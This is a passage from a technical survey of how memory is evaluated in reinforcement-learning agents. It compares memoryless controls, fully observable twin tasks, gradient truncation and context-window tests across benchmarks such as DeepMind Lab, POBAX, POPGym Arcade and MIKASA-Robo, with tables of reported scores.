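| Random | Random | Trained on up to 1,000, tested on 100 others | About as fast as the first | Much longer than necessary |

When the maze and goal stayed the same, a ratio near 1 did not indicate failure. The agent had stored a map of the maze in its weights during training, so its first trip was already efficient.

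When only the goal moved between episodes, the agent could not have learned the goal's location in training. Faster returns to the goal therefore suggest that it remembered something from the episode. It had already learned the layout of the walls in training, so it only had to remember where the goal was.

In random mazes, the agent seems to have searched without a map. Its average reward in unseen mazes rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then levelled off. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general way of exploring, and there was no sign that it remembered the unseen mazes. The result was the same in ten mazes it had seen in training, so its weights apparently did not hold usable maps of 1,000 mazes either.

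Averaging the ratio over episodes biases it upward, which matters when the result is only slightly above 1. Suppose a memoryless agent needs either 50 or 150 steps for each search, with equal probability, and finds the goal twice. The ratio of its first search time to its second is 1/3, 1, 1 or 3, which averages 1.33 even though the agent remembers nothing. Dhiman and colleagues define the ratio for a single episode and report averages over 100 episodes, so some of the apparent memory in the fixed mazes may come from this effect. The negative result in random mazes is more secure, because the ratio stayed near 1 despite the upward bias.

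They also placed agents trained on 1,000 mazes in two very simple ones, each with two routes to the goal. The agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one and 42.6% in the other, no better than chance. In the first, they tended to keep going in the direction they faced at the start. Maze generators of the kind used for training normally leave only one route between any two points, so the agents may never have had to choose between a longer and a shorter route. This makes the test less convincing than the timing.

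All of these results come from one type of agent. They show that it failed to remember new mazes, but they don't show that such mazes can be mastered without memory. Later agents have done much better in the random layouts of Memory Maze.

### When the memoryless agent serves as a control

Mirowski and colleagues had measured the same two search times in fixed mazes where the goal moved between episodes, and they included a memoryless agent. One of these mazes, the I-maze, has a central corridor and four arms, with the goal hidden in an alcove at the end of one arm. The agent has to remember which arm holds the goal, which takes two bits of memory.

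The table compares the memoryless agent with a plain LSTM agent and a larger agent that has two LSTM layers. The larger agent also receives its velocity, last action and last reward, and learns to predict depth. The scores are averages over the five best training runs, and the times come from the single best agent of each type.

| Maze | Agent | Score | First visit | Later visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
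| I-maze | Memoryless | 98 | 9.3 s | 9.0 s |
| I-maze | LSTM | 244 | 15.3 s | 3.2 s |
| I-maze | Larger agent | 268 | 8.8 s | 2.5 s |
| Small maze, random goal | Memoryless | 61 | 11.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Small maze, random goal | LSTM | 65 | 11.1 s | 9.2 s |
| Small maze, random goal | Larger agent | 96 | 14.0 s | 7.1 s |
| Large maze, random goal | Memoryless | 69 | 27.3 s | 28.2 s |
| Large maze, random goal | LSTM | 57 | 21.5 s | 29.7 s |
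| Large maze, random goal | Larger agent | 103 | 15.4 s | 15.0 s |

The I-maze gives the clearest evidence of memory. After first finding the goal, both recurrent agents took at most about a third as long to return to it, while the memoryless agent was barely faster.

In the small maze, the memoryless agent reached the goal 10% faster on later visits than on its first, although it could not have remembered the goal. The LSTM agent's 17% improvement is therefore hard to tell from noise. The larger agent halved its time, which is better evidence of memory.

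In the large maze, memory does not explain the scores. The memoryless agent beat the LSTM agent. The larger agent scored highest, but it took as long to return to the goal as to find it the first time. It searched faster than the others from the start, perhaps because it knew the fixed layout better or could track its own motion. However, it reached the goal in only 79 of 100 episodes, compared with 93 for the memoryless agent.

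Mirowski and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict an agent's location from its network's activity. In the small maze with a fixed goal, it identified the memoryless agent's location among 50 possibilities 64.3% of the time, so a single view is often enough to locate the agent in a familiar maze. In the I-maze, one recurrent agent reliably returned to the correct arm even though the classifier identified its location only 68.5% of the time. The agent represented diagonally opposite arms similarly, and reaching either takes the same sequence of turns, so it could remember which turns to make without keeping a precise record of its location.

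### Routes to a hidden platform

An agent's route can also be misleading. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) trained recurrent agents in a simple two-dimensional water maze outside DeepMind Lab. The pool is a square room with the hidden platform always near the same corner, so training can store the platform's location in the weights. An episode ends when the agent reaches the platform or after 200 steps, so the agent never has to return to it within an episode.

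An image classifier sorted the agents' routes into five types: going directly to the platform, taking a few detours, trying one corner before correcting course, circling the room, and getting stuck. Circling works because the platform is always the same distance from the walls, so an agent can follow a fixed track and eventually run into the platform without knowing which corner it is near.

When each wall had its own colour, nearly all agents learned to go directly to the platform. When opposite corners looked identical, the agents could not tell which of two corners was correct. They went to the nearer one, which was correct in half of the episodes, and the classifier labelled those episodes as direct navigation. When all four walls looked the same, the classifier still labelled about a quarter of the routes as direct. A straight path to the goal can therefore be a lucky guess, and only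 repeated returns to the goal after it has moved are good evidence of memory.

With a single poster on the north wall, agents mostly circled early in training and later relied more on direct routes and corner tests. The best policy there needs some memory, because the agent has to find the poster, work out where it is and then walk to the platform without turning to look again. Liu and Borisyuk did not train a memoryless agent to measure how much this memory helps.

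### Training with shortened gradients

An agent's training can limit what it learns to remember. To train a recurrent network, a learning algorithm usually works backward from each error through the computations that contributed to it, computing a gradient that is used to adjust the network's weights. Working back through a whole episode takes a lot of computer memory, so researchers usually limit this backward pass to a fixed number of steps.

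Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, compared this with a method that has no such cut. Real-time recurrent learning updates a running record of how each weight has affected the network's state, so it doesn't need to store past steps. The record is normally far too large to be practical. They made it manageable with a network they call eLSTM, in which each memory cell c depends on its own previous value but not on the other cells:

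c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + (1 − f(t)) · z(t).

Here z is the new content, and f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value the cell keeps. In an ordinary LSTM, every cell's update can depend on the whole previous state. A third network, feLSTM, is an eLSTM with those connections between cells restored. Its exact record is too large, so Irie and colleagues trained it with either a cut gradient or an approximation called SnAp-1.

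They tested the networks on Select Nonmatching Object, where episodes average about 100 steps, and Watermaze, where they average about 1,000. Each step lasts four frames of the game. The columns show the length of the training segments. In the rows marked "cut", the gradient stops at the end of each segment.

| Network and gradient | Nonmatching: 10 | 50 | 100 | Watermaze: 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
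| LSTM, cut | 9.3 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 15.3 | 17.2 | 37.6 |
| feLSTM, cut | 51.1 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 11.4 | 35.2 | 43.2 |
| eLSTM, cut | 54.5 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 15.8 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| feLSTM, SnAp-1 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 24.7 | 24.2 | 27.7 |
| eLSTM, not cut | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 54.8 |

The segment length also determines how often the weights change and how many rewards go into each value estimate, so the fairest comparison is between the two eLSTM rows in the same column, where only the gradient differs. In Select Nonmatching Object, the uncut gradient helped noticeably only with 10-step segments. In Watermaze, it helped at every length, most clearly at 10 steps, where the score rose from 15.8 to 40.2. The 9.2-point gain at 100 steps is less certain because the three runs of each method varied by more than 4 points.

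Irie and colleagues ran a memoryless network on only one level, Keys Doors Puzzle, which is in the reactive group. That network scored 26.6, and the eLSTM scored 26.1 with or without the cut, so memory brought no benefit within 400 million frames. Another recurrent agent had reached 54.6 after 10 billion frames, so memory might still help an agent that trains for longer.

The lowest Watermaze scores, between 11 and 18, could come from agents circling the pool. Testing a memoryless agent would help to check this explanation.

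### Why a short gradient does not prove a short memory

Cutting the gradient limits how far back training can trace an error, but it does not erase the network's state, which Irie and colleagues carry from one training segment to the next. If f stays at 0.999, a memory cell holds about 37% of its value after 1,000 steps, regardless of how many steps the gradient covers.

A network can learn to retain information over short intervals and then retain it over longer ones. Suppose an agent trains in corridors of many lengths, with gradients truncated at 10 steps. It can learn to retain the cue in the shortest corridors, and the same weights may then preserve it through a corridor of 80 steps. The recurrent agent that failed beyond 30 steps in bsuite's Memory Length had no shorter examples to learn from, because each length was a separate task.

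The transformer of Parisotto and colleagues was trained on segments of 95 steps, but each layer could also read stored activations from the previous 512 steps. No gradient flowed back into those stored activations, so training could improve how the network used old information but could not use later errors to correct how the network had stored it.

In Select Nonmatching Object, the length of the gradient does not determine an agent's score. With the gradient cut at 10 steps, the LSTM scored 9.3 and the eLSTM 54.5. This does not prove that the eLSTM remembered anything for more than 10 steps, because Irie and colleagues do not report how long the agent had to remember the object. All the networks also used a frozen image-processing module pretrained with a 100-step gradient, so even the 10-step agents benefited indirectly from a longer gradient.

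### Traces that could remain visible

None of these DeepMind Lab studies reports an observable trace that reveals the answer in Select Nonmatching Object or Watermaze, but none tested for one. An agent might carry information about the first object in its position or the direction it is looking, as the memoryless agent did in the wide corridor, unless the level resets both between rooms. In Watermaze, visible landmarks could show an agent where it is, but it would still have to remember where the platform was.

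Dhiman and colleagues come closest to such a test in their mazes. Missing apples could mark the corridors an agent has visited, provided eaten apples do not reappear. Removing all the apples, or the random wall textures, made no significant difference in unseen mazes. But those agents showed no sign of remembering the mazes, so the test does not rule out that a more capable agent would use such marks.

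## Comparing each task with a version that hides nothing

An agent may score low on a memory task because it lacked information or because it couldn't do the task even with that information. A fully observable version, which has the same dynamics and rewards but shows the agent all the relevant information, can help distinguish these causes. The auditor trains the same network in the same way on both versions and compares the returns.

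In the corridor with two doors, the twin would show the cue's colour in every cell. A memoryless agent earns 1 there and 0.5 in the original, so it loses 0.5 when it can't see the colour. The score of 1 is also a target for agents with memory. A recurrent agent that earns 0.9 in the original corridor recovers 80% of that loss.

### Battleship at three levels

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, by Tao, Guo and colleagues, calls a task memory improvable if agents with more information about its state score higher than agents with less, all else being roughly equal. According to the paper, a small gap in scores suggests either that the missing information matters little or that something else, such as the training settings, is limiting the agents' scores.

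Their example is Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. At the lowest level of observability, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. At the middle level, which they call perfect memory, it sees a grid of all its past hits and misses. At the highest level, it also sees the ships.

In the training version, four ships cover 14 squares of a 10 × 10 grid. Each shot costs 1 point, sinking all the ships earns 100, and the agent cannot fire at the same square twice. An agent that sees the ships needs 14 shots and earns 86. One that fires at random needs about 94 shots on average and earns about 6. An agent with a perfect record of its shots scores somewhere in between, because it still has to find the ships.

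The last two levels therefore set different ceilings, and an agent with memory can reach at most the one set by perfect memory. For Battleship, Tao and colleagues use a ceiling of this kind, the average return of a program that chooses each shot from what past hits and misses imply about the remaining ships.

Using the full state as the ceiling can make a task look memory improvable when it isn't. Suppose the corridor with two doors had no cue. An agent that could see which door was correct would earn 1, and every other agent would earn 0.5. The gap would be as large as in the original corridor, but memory couldn't close it because there would be no cue to remember.

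The rule against repeated shots also affects the gap. The program removes used squares from the agent's choices, so even a memoryless agent never repeats a shot. The gap therefore measures the value of remembering which shots hit and missed, but not of remembering which squares the agent has already tried.

### Masked bodies and single Atari frames

Masked continuous control, like the PyBullet tasks described earlier, hides either the positions or the velocities of simulated bodies, such as the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker. An agent sometimes needs only two steps of history. Tao and colleagues compared three agents, each trained 30 times: a memoryless agent with the masked observation, a memoryless agent with the full state, and a recurrent agent with the masked observation.

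The recurrent agent scored higher than the full-state agent more often than not, even though the full-state agent should have the advantage because it doesn't have to infer anything. For example, the recurrent agent scored higher in Ant and Walker when it saw only positions.

If a recurrent agent with masked observations outscores a memoryless agent that sees the full state, memory of the missing features cannot explain the lead. The full state already contains everything an agent needs to choose the best action, so past observations add no information. The lead must come from something else, such as a network that is easier to train or better suited to the task. Suppose the memoryless agent scores 2,000 with masked observations and 3,000 with the full state, while the recurrent agent scores 3,500 with masked observations. Someone who tested only the two agents with masked observations would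 credit memory with a gain of 1,500, even though showing the memoryless agent the full state adds only 1,000.

A fourth agent, recurrent and given the full state, would help separate the effect of the network from that of the information. Tao and colleagues later trained such an agent for the velocity-only Walker and HalfCheetah tasks and used it as the ceiling because it did better than a memoryless one. Their floor was still a memoryless agent, so the gap between floor and ceiling reflects a change in both network and information.

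Atari games raise a similar problem. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Since 2015, researchers have usually given agents the last four frames and treated the game as fully observable. Also in 2015, Hausknecht and Stone tested recurrent agents on single frames. According to Tao and colleagues' summary of the results, the extra frames gave no consistent advantage, and different algorithms gained in different games. A high score from single frames is therefore weak evidence of memory unless researchers also test the same network with the missing information restored.

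### Training settings that change the gap

To test how much ordinary training choices matter, Tao and colleagues also trained networks with 32, 64 and 256 units in each hidden layer on the velocity-only Walker. Wider networks scored consistently higher, though the second increase in width helped less than the first. This supports Morad and colleagues' concern that memory networks may score higher partly because they are larger.

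Another test changed how many copies of a maze ran in parallel during training. Over 10 million total steps, the agent goes through about 1,220 rounds of updates with 64 copies but only about 305 with 256 copies, each based on four times as much experience. Training with 256 copies generally gave better results, even though the agents saw the same amount of data.

A task can appear memory improvable under one set of training conditions and not under another. For example, if neither agent learns to reach the goal, the agent that sees the map will do no better than the one that doesn't. Tao and colleagues recommend fixing the network width and the number of copies for each task, then tuning settings such as the learning rate separately for each algorithm.

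They attribute POPGym's finding that memory doesn't help in games such as Battleship to differences in tuning and testing. In their own version of Battleship, all three memory algorithms beat the memoryless agent. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because both the game and the settings differed from POPGym's.

### What the gaps in POBAX contain

Tao and colleagues built the POBAX suite from tasks on which an agent with more information visibly outscores a memoryless one. The tasks include a T-maze, Battleship, mazes, control of moving bodies and a survival game. The researchers tested recurrent PPO, a variant of it designed for partial observability, and a Transformer-XL agent, with 30 runs of each. On every task, all three scored between the memoryless agent and the agent with more information.

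The T-maze has the simplest gap between remembering and guessing. The correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one loses 0.1, so before discounting, an agent that remembers the cue earns 4 and one that guesses averages 1.95. The version that hides nothing keeps the cue in the observation all the way to the junction and is otherwise the same.

Other gaps are harder to interpret. In the mazes, the agent normally sees only a 3 × 2 area in front of it, while the ceiling agent sees the whole map and the goal. An agent with perfect memory would still have to search for the goal, so part of the gap comes from searching. In the image versions of Ant and HalfCheetah, the memoryless agent receives a single 32 × 32 picture, while the ceiling agent receives 27 or 18 exact numbers, so some of the gap comes from the difficulty of reading the picture.

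In RockSample, the ceiling agent is not given everything that perfect memory would retain. The task is to explore a grid of good and bad rocks with a sensor that is always right at zero distance but only 75% reliable at the greatest distance. The ceiling agent's observation lists only the latest reading for each rock. An agent that remembered three independent readings from the greatest distance and took the majority would be right 84% of the time, rather than 75%. However, the ceiling agent was recurrent, so it may have learned to combine readings.

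Tao and colleagues also created a gap by hiding more information. The normal screen in the survival game Crafter already leaves out much of the world. They cropped out the inventory as well, so the agent had to remember what it was carrying. This kind of control tests memory for specific information even when researchers cannot reveal the full state.

### Ten games in two versions

Wang, He and colleagues avoid several of these problems in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* by using the same image size and the same five actions in both versions of every task. Their suite has ten games, each with three levels of difficulty, two image sizes and two levels of observability, for a total of 120 configurations. They trained a memoryless network and seven networks with memory, five times each.

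In most of the games, the visible version shows only what an agent with perfect memory could have reconstructed. In Battleship, for example, the agent moves a cursor and fires. The visible version shows all past hits and misses, while the hidden version shows only the marker under the cursor. Neither shows the ships. In Navigator, the hidden version shows the treasure and the explosives at the first step, and only the agent's position after that.

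Skittles nearly meets this standard. The agent dodges falling blocks, each of which has a 50% chance of being visible at any step. A block falls through 11 tiles before it reaches the agent, so it has a 1 − 0.5¹¹, or 99.95%, chance of being visible at least once. But it may first appear late, when the agent has less time to move than in the fully visible version.

Wang, He and colleagues define two measures. The observability gap is how much a memory agent loses when information is hidden:

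observability gap = memory agent's return, visible − memory agent's return, hidden.

The memory bias is how much adding memory changes the return when memory isn't needed:

memory bias = memory agent's return, visible − memoryless agent's return, visible.

These are related to the ordinary memory gap, which compares the two agents on the hidden version. Writing out the four returns gives

memory gap = memoryless agent's loss from hiding + memory bias − observability gap.

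On the hard level of NoisyPole, a pole-balancing game with random disturbances, a memoryless network scored 0.66 on the hidden version and 0.70 on the visible one. The LRU, a recurrent network with a linear state update, scored 0.97 on both. Hiding the cart and pole therefore accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.31 memory gap, and the other 0.27 is memory bias. Without the visible version, the full gap would look like strong evidence that the task needs memory.

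### When memory lowers the score

When everything was visible, each of the seven memory networks scored lower on average than the memoryless network. Each memory network had a connection that let the policy bypass the memory, so it could have acted without using past observations, but the trained networks' value estimates still depended on old observations.

Ranking networks by their average return on the hidden tasks can obscure differences between them. The Gated Delta Net and the MinGRU had almost the same average return, 0.469 and 0.471. But the Gated Delta Net's observability gap was 0.090 smaller, and its memory bias was 0.091 more negative. It lost less when information was hidden, but also did worse when everything was visible.

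The average penalty varies by network and game. For the LRU, it comes entirely from Tetris. Across the other nine games, the LRU scored about 0.02 above the memoryless network on the visible versions. In Tetris, it scored about −0.98 at every level, while the memoryless network scored between −0.21 and −0.57. The Tetris figures may contain a copying error, because the memoryless network's means and standard deviations are identical in the visible and hidden versions at all three levels. The MinGRU would still have an average penalty without Tetris, largely because it did badly in Navigator.

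Wang, He and colleagues also varied the size of the memory in Battleship and Mine Sweeper. Adding layers beyond a certain point tended to worsen the memory bias, and enlarging the recurrent state tended to shrink the observability gap. Larger memories may help an agent recover hidden information but also make the policy harder to train. The average penalty also appeared with PPO on the easy levels and with DQN in three games, so it isn't specific to one learning algorithm.

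### Equal scores with different causes

The table gives mean returns, with the visible version first and the hidden version second. The human scores come from five players.

| Game and level | LRU | Memoryless | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, easy | 0.91 / 0.44 | 0.88 / −0.20 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Battleship, easy | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.42 |
| CartPole, easy | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.86 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
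| CartPole, hard | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.31 | 0.12 / 0.07 |
| AutoEncode, easy | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.28 |
| Breakout, easy | 0.77 / 0.49 | 0.86 / −0.01 | 0.10 / −0.84 |

In Navigator, the LRU loses about half its score when the treasure and explosives disappear after the first step. Human players' scores don't drop, so a high score is still possible in the hidden version, and the LRU loses points because it fails to use what it saw.

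The LRU scored 0.99 on both versions of easy CartPole. This is weak evidence that its memory worked, because the memoryless network scored 0.86 on the hidden version, so most of the score does not require memory. On the hard level, the LRU's scores are again nearly equal, but the memoryless network drops from 0.95 to 0.31 when information is hidden, which makes the LRU's result good evidence of successful memory. Easy Battleship shows the same pattern, with the memoryless network falling from 0.70 to 0.20 while the LRU barely changes.

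The networks' scores on AutoEncode, an image version of POPGym's Autoencode, are equal for a different reason. Both networks scored about 0.25, as expected from guessing among four suits, even when the whole sequence of cards was on the screen. The people scored 0.79 with the sequence visible and 0.28 without it. The networks had not learned the game, so hiding the cards could not lower their scores. Someone who looked only at the gap between the networks' scores would wrongly conclude that AutoEncode doesn't need memory.

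Sometimes an agent does better with less information. On the hard level of Battleship, the LRU scored 0.47 on the visible version and 0.60 on the hidden one. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable score, so the lower score on the visible version must come from training.

A large gap does not necessarily mean that a task needs long-term memory either, because the comparison shows whether memory matters but not how far back it has to reach. In the hidden version of Breakout, the ball disappears whenever it moves down. The agent only has to remember the ball's path from a few steps earlier, yet the memoryless network's score falls by 0.87.

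### Robots that remember a colour

In *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2025) present MIKASA-Robo, a suite of 32 tasks in which a simulated robot arm handles objects on a table. To check that the tasks were solvable, they gave a memoryless PPO agent the complete state, including the fact it would otherwise have had to remember. The agent solved all 32 tasks, so the movements are not too hard for the algorithm.

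In one task, RememberColor, the agent sees a coloured cube for five steps. The cube vanishes for five steps, and then three, five or nine cubes appear, one of which is the same colour as the first. Given camera images, an LSTM agent did better than a memoryless one when there were three cubes, but both had success rates near zero when there were five or nine.

Cherepanov and colleagues attribute the drop to greater demands on memory. That explanation is incomplete, because an agent that forgot the colour and touched a cube at random would still succeed 20% of the time with five cubes and 11% with nine. Scores near zero suggest that the agents had not learned to reach for any cube. The delay is also the same at every level, and the amount to remember rises only from about 1.6 bits to 3.2.

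The full-information control cannot show whether memory is the main problem, because it both reveals the colour and replaces the camera images with exact numbers. MIKASA-Robo lets researchers combine types of input, so a closer comparison would keep the images and add only the colour of the correct cube. If agents still failed with that input, memory would not be the main problem.

Cherepanov and colleagues also found a possible shortcut in robot models that plan several actions at once. In a shell game with three mugs, OpenVLA, a large model that turns images and instructions into movements, touched the correct mug in 47% of episodes when it planned eight actions at a time, but in only 12% when it planned four. They suggest that a long plan made while the cue is still visible can carry the robot toward the right answer. The ball is visible for five steps, so an eight-step plan made at the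 start continues for three steps after the ball disappears.

### Pushing blocks and trying doors

*Remember what you did?* (2026) uses a simpler control, the Push-T task, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and the current view is enough to choose the next move. The other four tasks, which make up Memory-T-Bench, have the same physics but hide part of what has happened. The paper compares a memoryless policy with CAMP, which adds a compressed memory of the robot's past actions to the same kind of action network. Both learn by imitating demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 50 trials.

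| Task | What the current view may not show | Memoryless | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Nothing relevant | 94% | 98% |
| Multi-Goals | Which of three goals the block has visited | 56% | 94% |
| Swap-Direct | Where two blocks started | 74% | 94% |
| Swap-Shuffle | Where two blocks started, with random placement | 48% | 92% |
| Find-Track | Which tracks have already failed | 62% | 90% |

The near tie on Push-T suggests that CAMP's lead on the other tasks does not come from better pushing. But the comparison is inexact, because the other tasks also require more work. In Multi-Goals, the robot must push the block into three regions. If each push succeeded independently at the Push-T rate, the memoryless policy would complete the task 83% of the time and CAMP 94%. CAMP matches its estimate, but the memoryless policy falls well below its own, so the extra pushing explains only part of the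 gap.

Multi-Goals doesn't strictly require memory. The robot may visit the three goals in any order, so a memoryless policy could reach them all by always pushing the block clockwise to the next one. The trained policy probably didn't learn to do this, because the demonstrations it imitated need not have followed one fixed order. Its success rate varied between 26% and 56% as the number of demonstrations changed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

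In Find-Track, only one of three tracks lets the block through, and the robot must not try the same one twice. A policy that chose a track at random each time would succeed with probability

1/3 + (2/3)(1/3) + (2/3)(1/3)(1/3) = 17/27,

or about 63%. The memoryless policy's 62% is therefore about what one would expect from an agent that remembers nothing, even though it looks like a fairly good score.

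A second suite, Memory-Manip-Bench, has seven tasks in three dimensions. CAMP averaged 64.3% and the memoryless policy 40.9%. The difference was largest when the robot had to swap two blocks (86% to 18%). In Open-Door, where the robot has to find which of three doors is unlocked, the memoryless policy did slightly better (54% to 50%). *Remember what you did?* describes that task as having no clear need for memory.

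In each of three tasks on a physical robot, the memoryless policy failed all ten trials and CAMP succeeded in seven of ten. In a fourth task, the robot had to find which of three holes would accept a peg. The memoryless policy succeeded in 5 of 15 trials, the one-in-three rate expected from a random first guess, and CAMP succeeded in 11.

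## Changing the agent's window and the delay before recall

Changing the agent's window, or the delay between a cue and the decision that depends on it, can show how far back the agent has to remember, which a fully observable twin cannot. Cherepanov and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that compares the agent's context length with the task's recall delays.

### Setting the context below the shortest delay

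The auditor lists every event that a later decision depends on and pairs it with that decision. If there are no such pairs, the task cannot test memory. For each pair, the recall delay is

ξ = tᵣ − tₑ − Δt + 1,

where tₑ is the step at which the event begins, Δt is how many more steps it lasts, and tᵣ is the step of the decision.

Suppose the doors in the two-door corridor are 21 moves from the cue. The agent sees the cue only at step 0, so tₑ and Δt are 0, and it opens a door at step 21. The recall delay is 21 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 22. If the cue stayed visible for the first five steps, Δt would be 4 and the delay would be 18, because the agent could use the last time it saw the cue.

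The auditor then subtracts one from the shortest delay in the task. Cherepanov and colleagues call the result, here 21, the context memory border. When a transformer agent with a 21-step context reaches the doors, its input covers steps 1 to 21 and just misses the cue. If it still chooses correctly, it must have carried the information forward in some other way. With a 22-step context, it could read the cue directly.

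An error of one step can therefore reverse the conclusion. For the easy level of POPGym's Repeat Previous, Cherepanov and colleagues estimate a delay of 5, which puts the border at 4. But in Morad and colleagues' experiments, the agent with four stacked frames scored 1.00 on that level, which suggests that four observations contain the answer. It is safer to train agents with windows just below and just above the border and check that the score changes there.

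*Decision Titan* (2026) applies the method in a very small T-maze. The agent sees a cue, waits five steps and then chooses, which makes a dependency of six steps. Both agents tested had a context of five steps. The standard Decision Transformer failed, while a version with an added memory that keeps learning during the episode succeeded. This is clean evidence that the second agent used information from outside its context window, although the cue was only one step outside it.

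### Tasks with many different delays

The procedure is easy to apply when a task has one delay. Many tasks have a wide range, as Cherepanov and colleagues' estimates show.

| Task | Recall delays | Context memory border |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat Previous, easy | 5 | 4 |
| Autoencode | 2 to 104 | 1 |
| Memory Maze, 9 × 9 | 28 to 1,000 | 27 |
| Memory Maze, 15 × 15 | 45 to 4,000 | 44 |

The range for Autoencode fits the version in which the agent reproduces a 52-card deck in reverse. The delay is 2 for the last card it saw and rises to 104 for the first. If the agent reproduced the deck in its original order, every delay would be 53, and the border would rise from 1 to 52.

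In the original order, an agent with a window of 52 steps that retained nothing from outside it could only guess the suits, and would be right 25% of the time. In reverse order, it could read the 26 most recent cards from its window and guess the other 26, for an average of 62.5%. Someone who knew that the delays ran up to 104 steps might take that score as a sign of fairly good long-term memory, even though the agent was only guessing the cards outside its window.

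The Memory Maze ranges may also leave out the shortest delays. Their upper ends are the episode lengths. Their lower ends seem to come from the oracle's scores, which average one object every 28.7 steps in the small maze and every 45.6 in the large one, so some delays must be shorter. In the two-dimensional version by Burchi and colleagues, the agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it. An object two cells away is out of sight, and the agent may need to find it again almost at once. A context of 27 steps therefore doesn't guarantee that every success in the small maze depends on information from outside the window.

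One remedy is to record the delay before each decision and score short and long delays separately. In Memory Maze, the benchmark would record when the agent last saw the object it is looking for. The total score cannot show whether an agent remembers objects from 1,000 steps ago or only returns quickly to those it passed recently.

### Fixed and varied corridors

Cherepanov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in MiniGrid-Memory using a transformer agent with a context of 14 steps. The agent appeared competent when the corridor's length varied between episodes but failed when the length was always 21. Many of the varied corridors were short enough for the cue to remain in the agent's context, so the average score mostly reflected short-term memory.

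The fixed corridor gives the clearer result, but it provides no short examples to learn from, so a failure might come from training rather than from a limit on what the network can retain. Training on corridors of varied length and testing each length separately would keep the short corridors for learning while preventing good scores on them from obscuring failures on longer ones.

A comparison of two imitation-learning agents supports this concern. The Decision Transformer failed once the corridor was longer than its window, while an LSTM trained to copy recorded actions could carry a cue through corridors longer than those in its training data. But the LSTM's performance collapsed when Cherepanov and colleagues trained it only on very long corridors.

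*Memo* reported a similar difficulty in its long T-maze. The version that carried only a recurrent summary took ten times as long as the full-context transformer to first reach an average reward of 1. For the model to learn what to keep, error signals had to pass back through every segment between the junction and the cue.

### How information gets past a short window

When the context is below the border, the cue is outside the window, but the window can still contain traces of it. In POPGym's Repeat First, the recall delay can reach hundreds of steps, yet an agent can solve the task with two steps of history by copying its last answer. Strauss and colleagues trained agents with a very short context in MiniGrid-Memory, and those agents stored the cue in their own movements. The procedure therefore works as intended only if the auditor has also ruled out such traces.

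An agent may also be able to use information from before its stated window. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, tested a transformer with three layers, each of which could attend to the latest 40 steps. The top layer can read a result that the middle layer computed 39 steps earlier, and that result can depend on one the bottom layer computed 39 steps before that. The bottom layer can also look back 39 steps, so information can come from as far back as 117 steps. With a recall delay of 50 steps, the event would lie outside the nominal window, but the agent could still get information about it through stored results.

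Other agents combine a window with a recurrent network. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) placed an agent in a 3D room with three objects. When the agent looked at an object, it received a made-up name for that object. The objects then moved to new positions, and the agent had to pick up the one whose name it was then given. Choosing at random would succeed a third of the time.

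The agent had an LSTM and a buffer that stored its observations. Episodes usually took a well-trained agent 80 to 120 steps, but the agent still learned efficiently when the buffer held only the latest 50 steps. Hill and colleagues were surprised, and inferred that the LSTM was retaining what the buffer lost. That is plausible, because agents with an LSTM and no buffer averaged 61% under the same training objectives, though the runs varied widely.

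However, this agent did not have to remember as far back as the length of the episode suggests. If it knew the names of two objects, it could work out the third by elimination, so the buffer only had to reach back to the second name. Hill and colleagues did not report how long ago that was. The agent failed with a buffer of 20 steps, but it succeeded again when it stored observations only for a few steps after the language input changed. The 20 slots could then cover much more than 20 steps of the episode.

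### Two meanings of "long-term"

Ni and colleagues call their transformer's recall over 1,500 steps long-term memory because the information is old. It is short-term memory under Cherepanov and colleagues' definition, because all 1,500 steps are in the transformer's context.

An advantage of Ni and colleagues' usage is that a task's demand doesn't depend on the agent, so researchers can directly compare a transformer with an LSTM on a 1,500-step corridor. Even an agent with the cue in its context has to learn to find that one useful observation among 1,500, and it may still fail to use it.

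Under Cherepanov and colleagues' usage, reading a record is different from retaining information without one. The difference affects how much storage an agent needs. In Wang, Xue and colleagues' experiments, a transformer that kept its whole history needed 24.58 megabytes per agent after 4,000 steps, while a GRU needed 3.1 kilobytes. An agent that must run indefinitely cannot keep adding to its record, so success with a full-length context is weak evidence of how well such an agent would perform.

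The stricter usage also has odd results. A recurrent network takes in one step at a time, so recalling something from the previous step counts as "long-term" memory, while a transformer with a context of 1,500 steps shows only "short-term" memory when it recalls a cue from 1,499 steps ago. If the transformer still succeeded with a context a few steps shorter, its memory would be called long-term. Neither usage is wrong, but a claim of long-term memory is hard to interpret without both the recall delay and the context length.

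### Replacing an old cue

Recall delay also doesn't measure whether an agent can replace information that has become useless. The Endless T-Maze of Shchendrigin and colleagues, a chain of corridors, tests this directly. An episode with ten corridors of ten steps lasts about 100 steps, but the agent never needs a cue much more than ten steps old.

The table shows each agent's success rate in corridors up to ten steps long. FFM is a memory made of gradually fading traces, and SHM is the Stable Hadamard Memory. Shchendrigin and colleagues trained and tested each agent on the same kind of corridor.

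| Corridor lengths | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | Gated transformer | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
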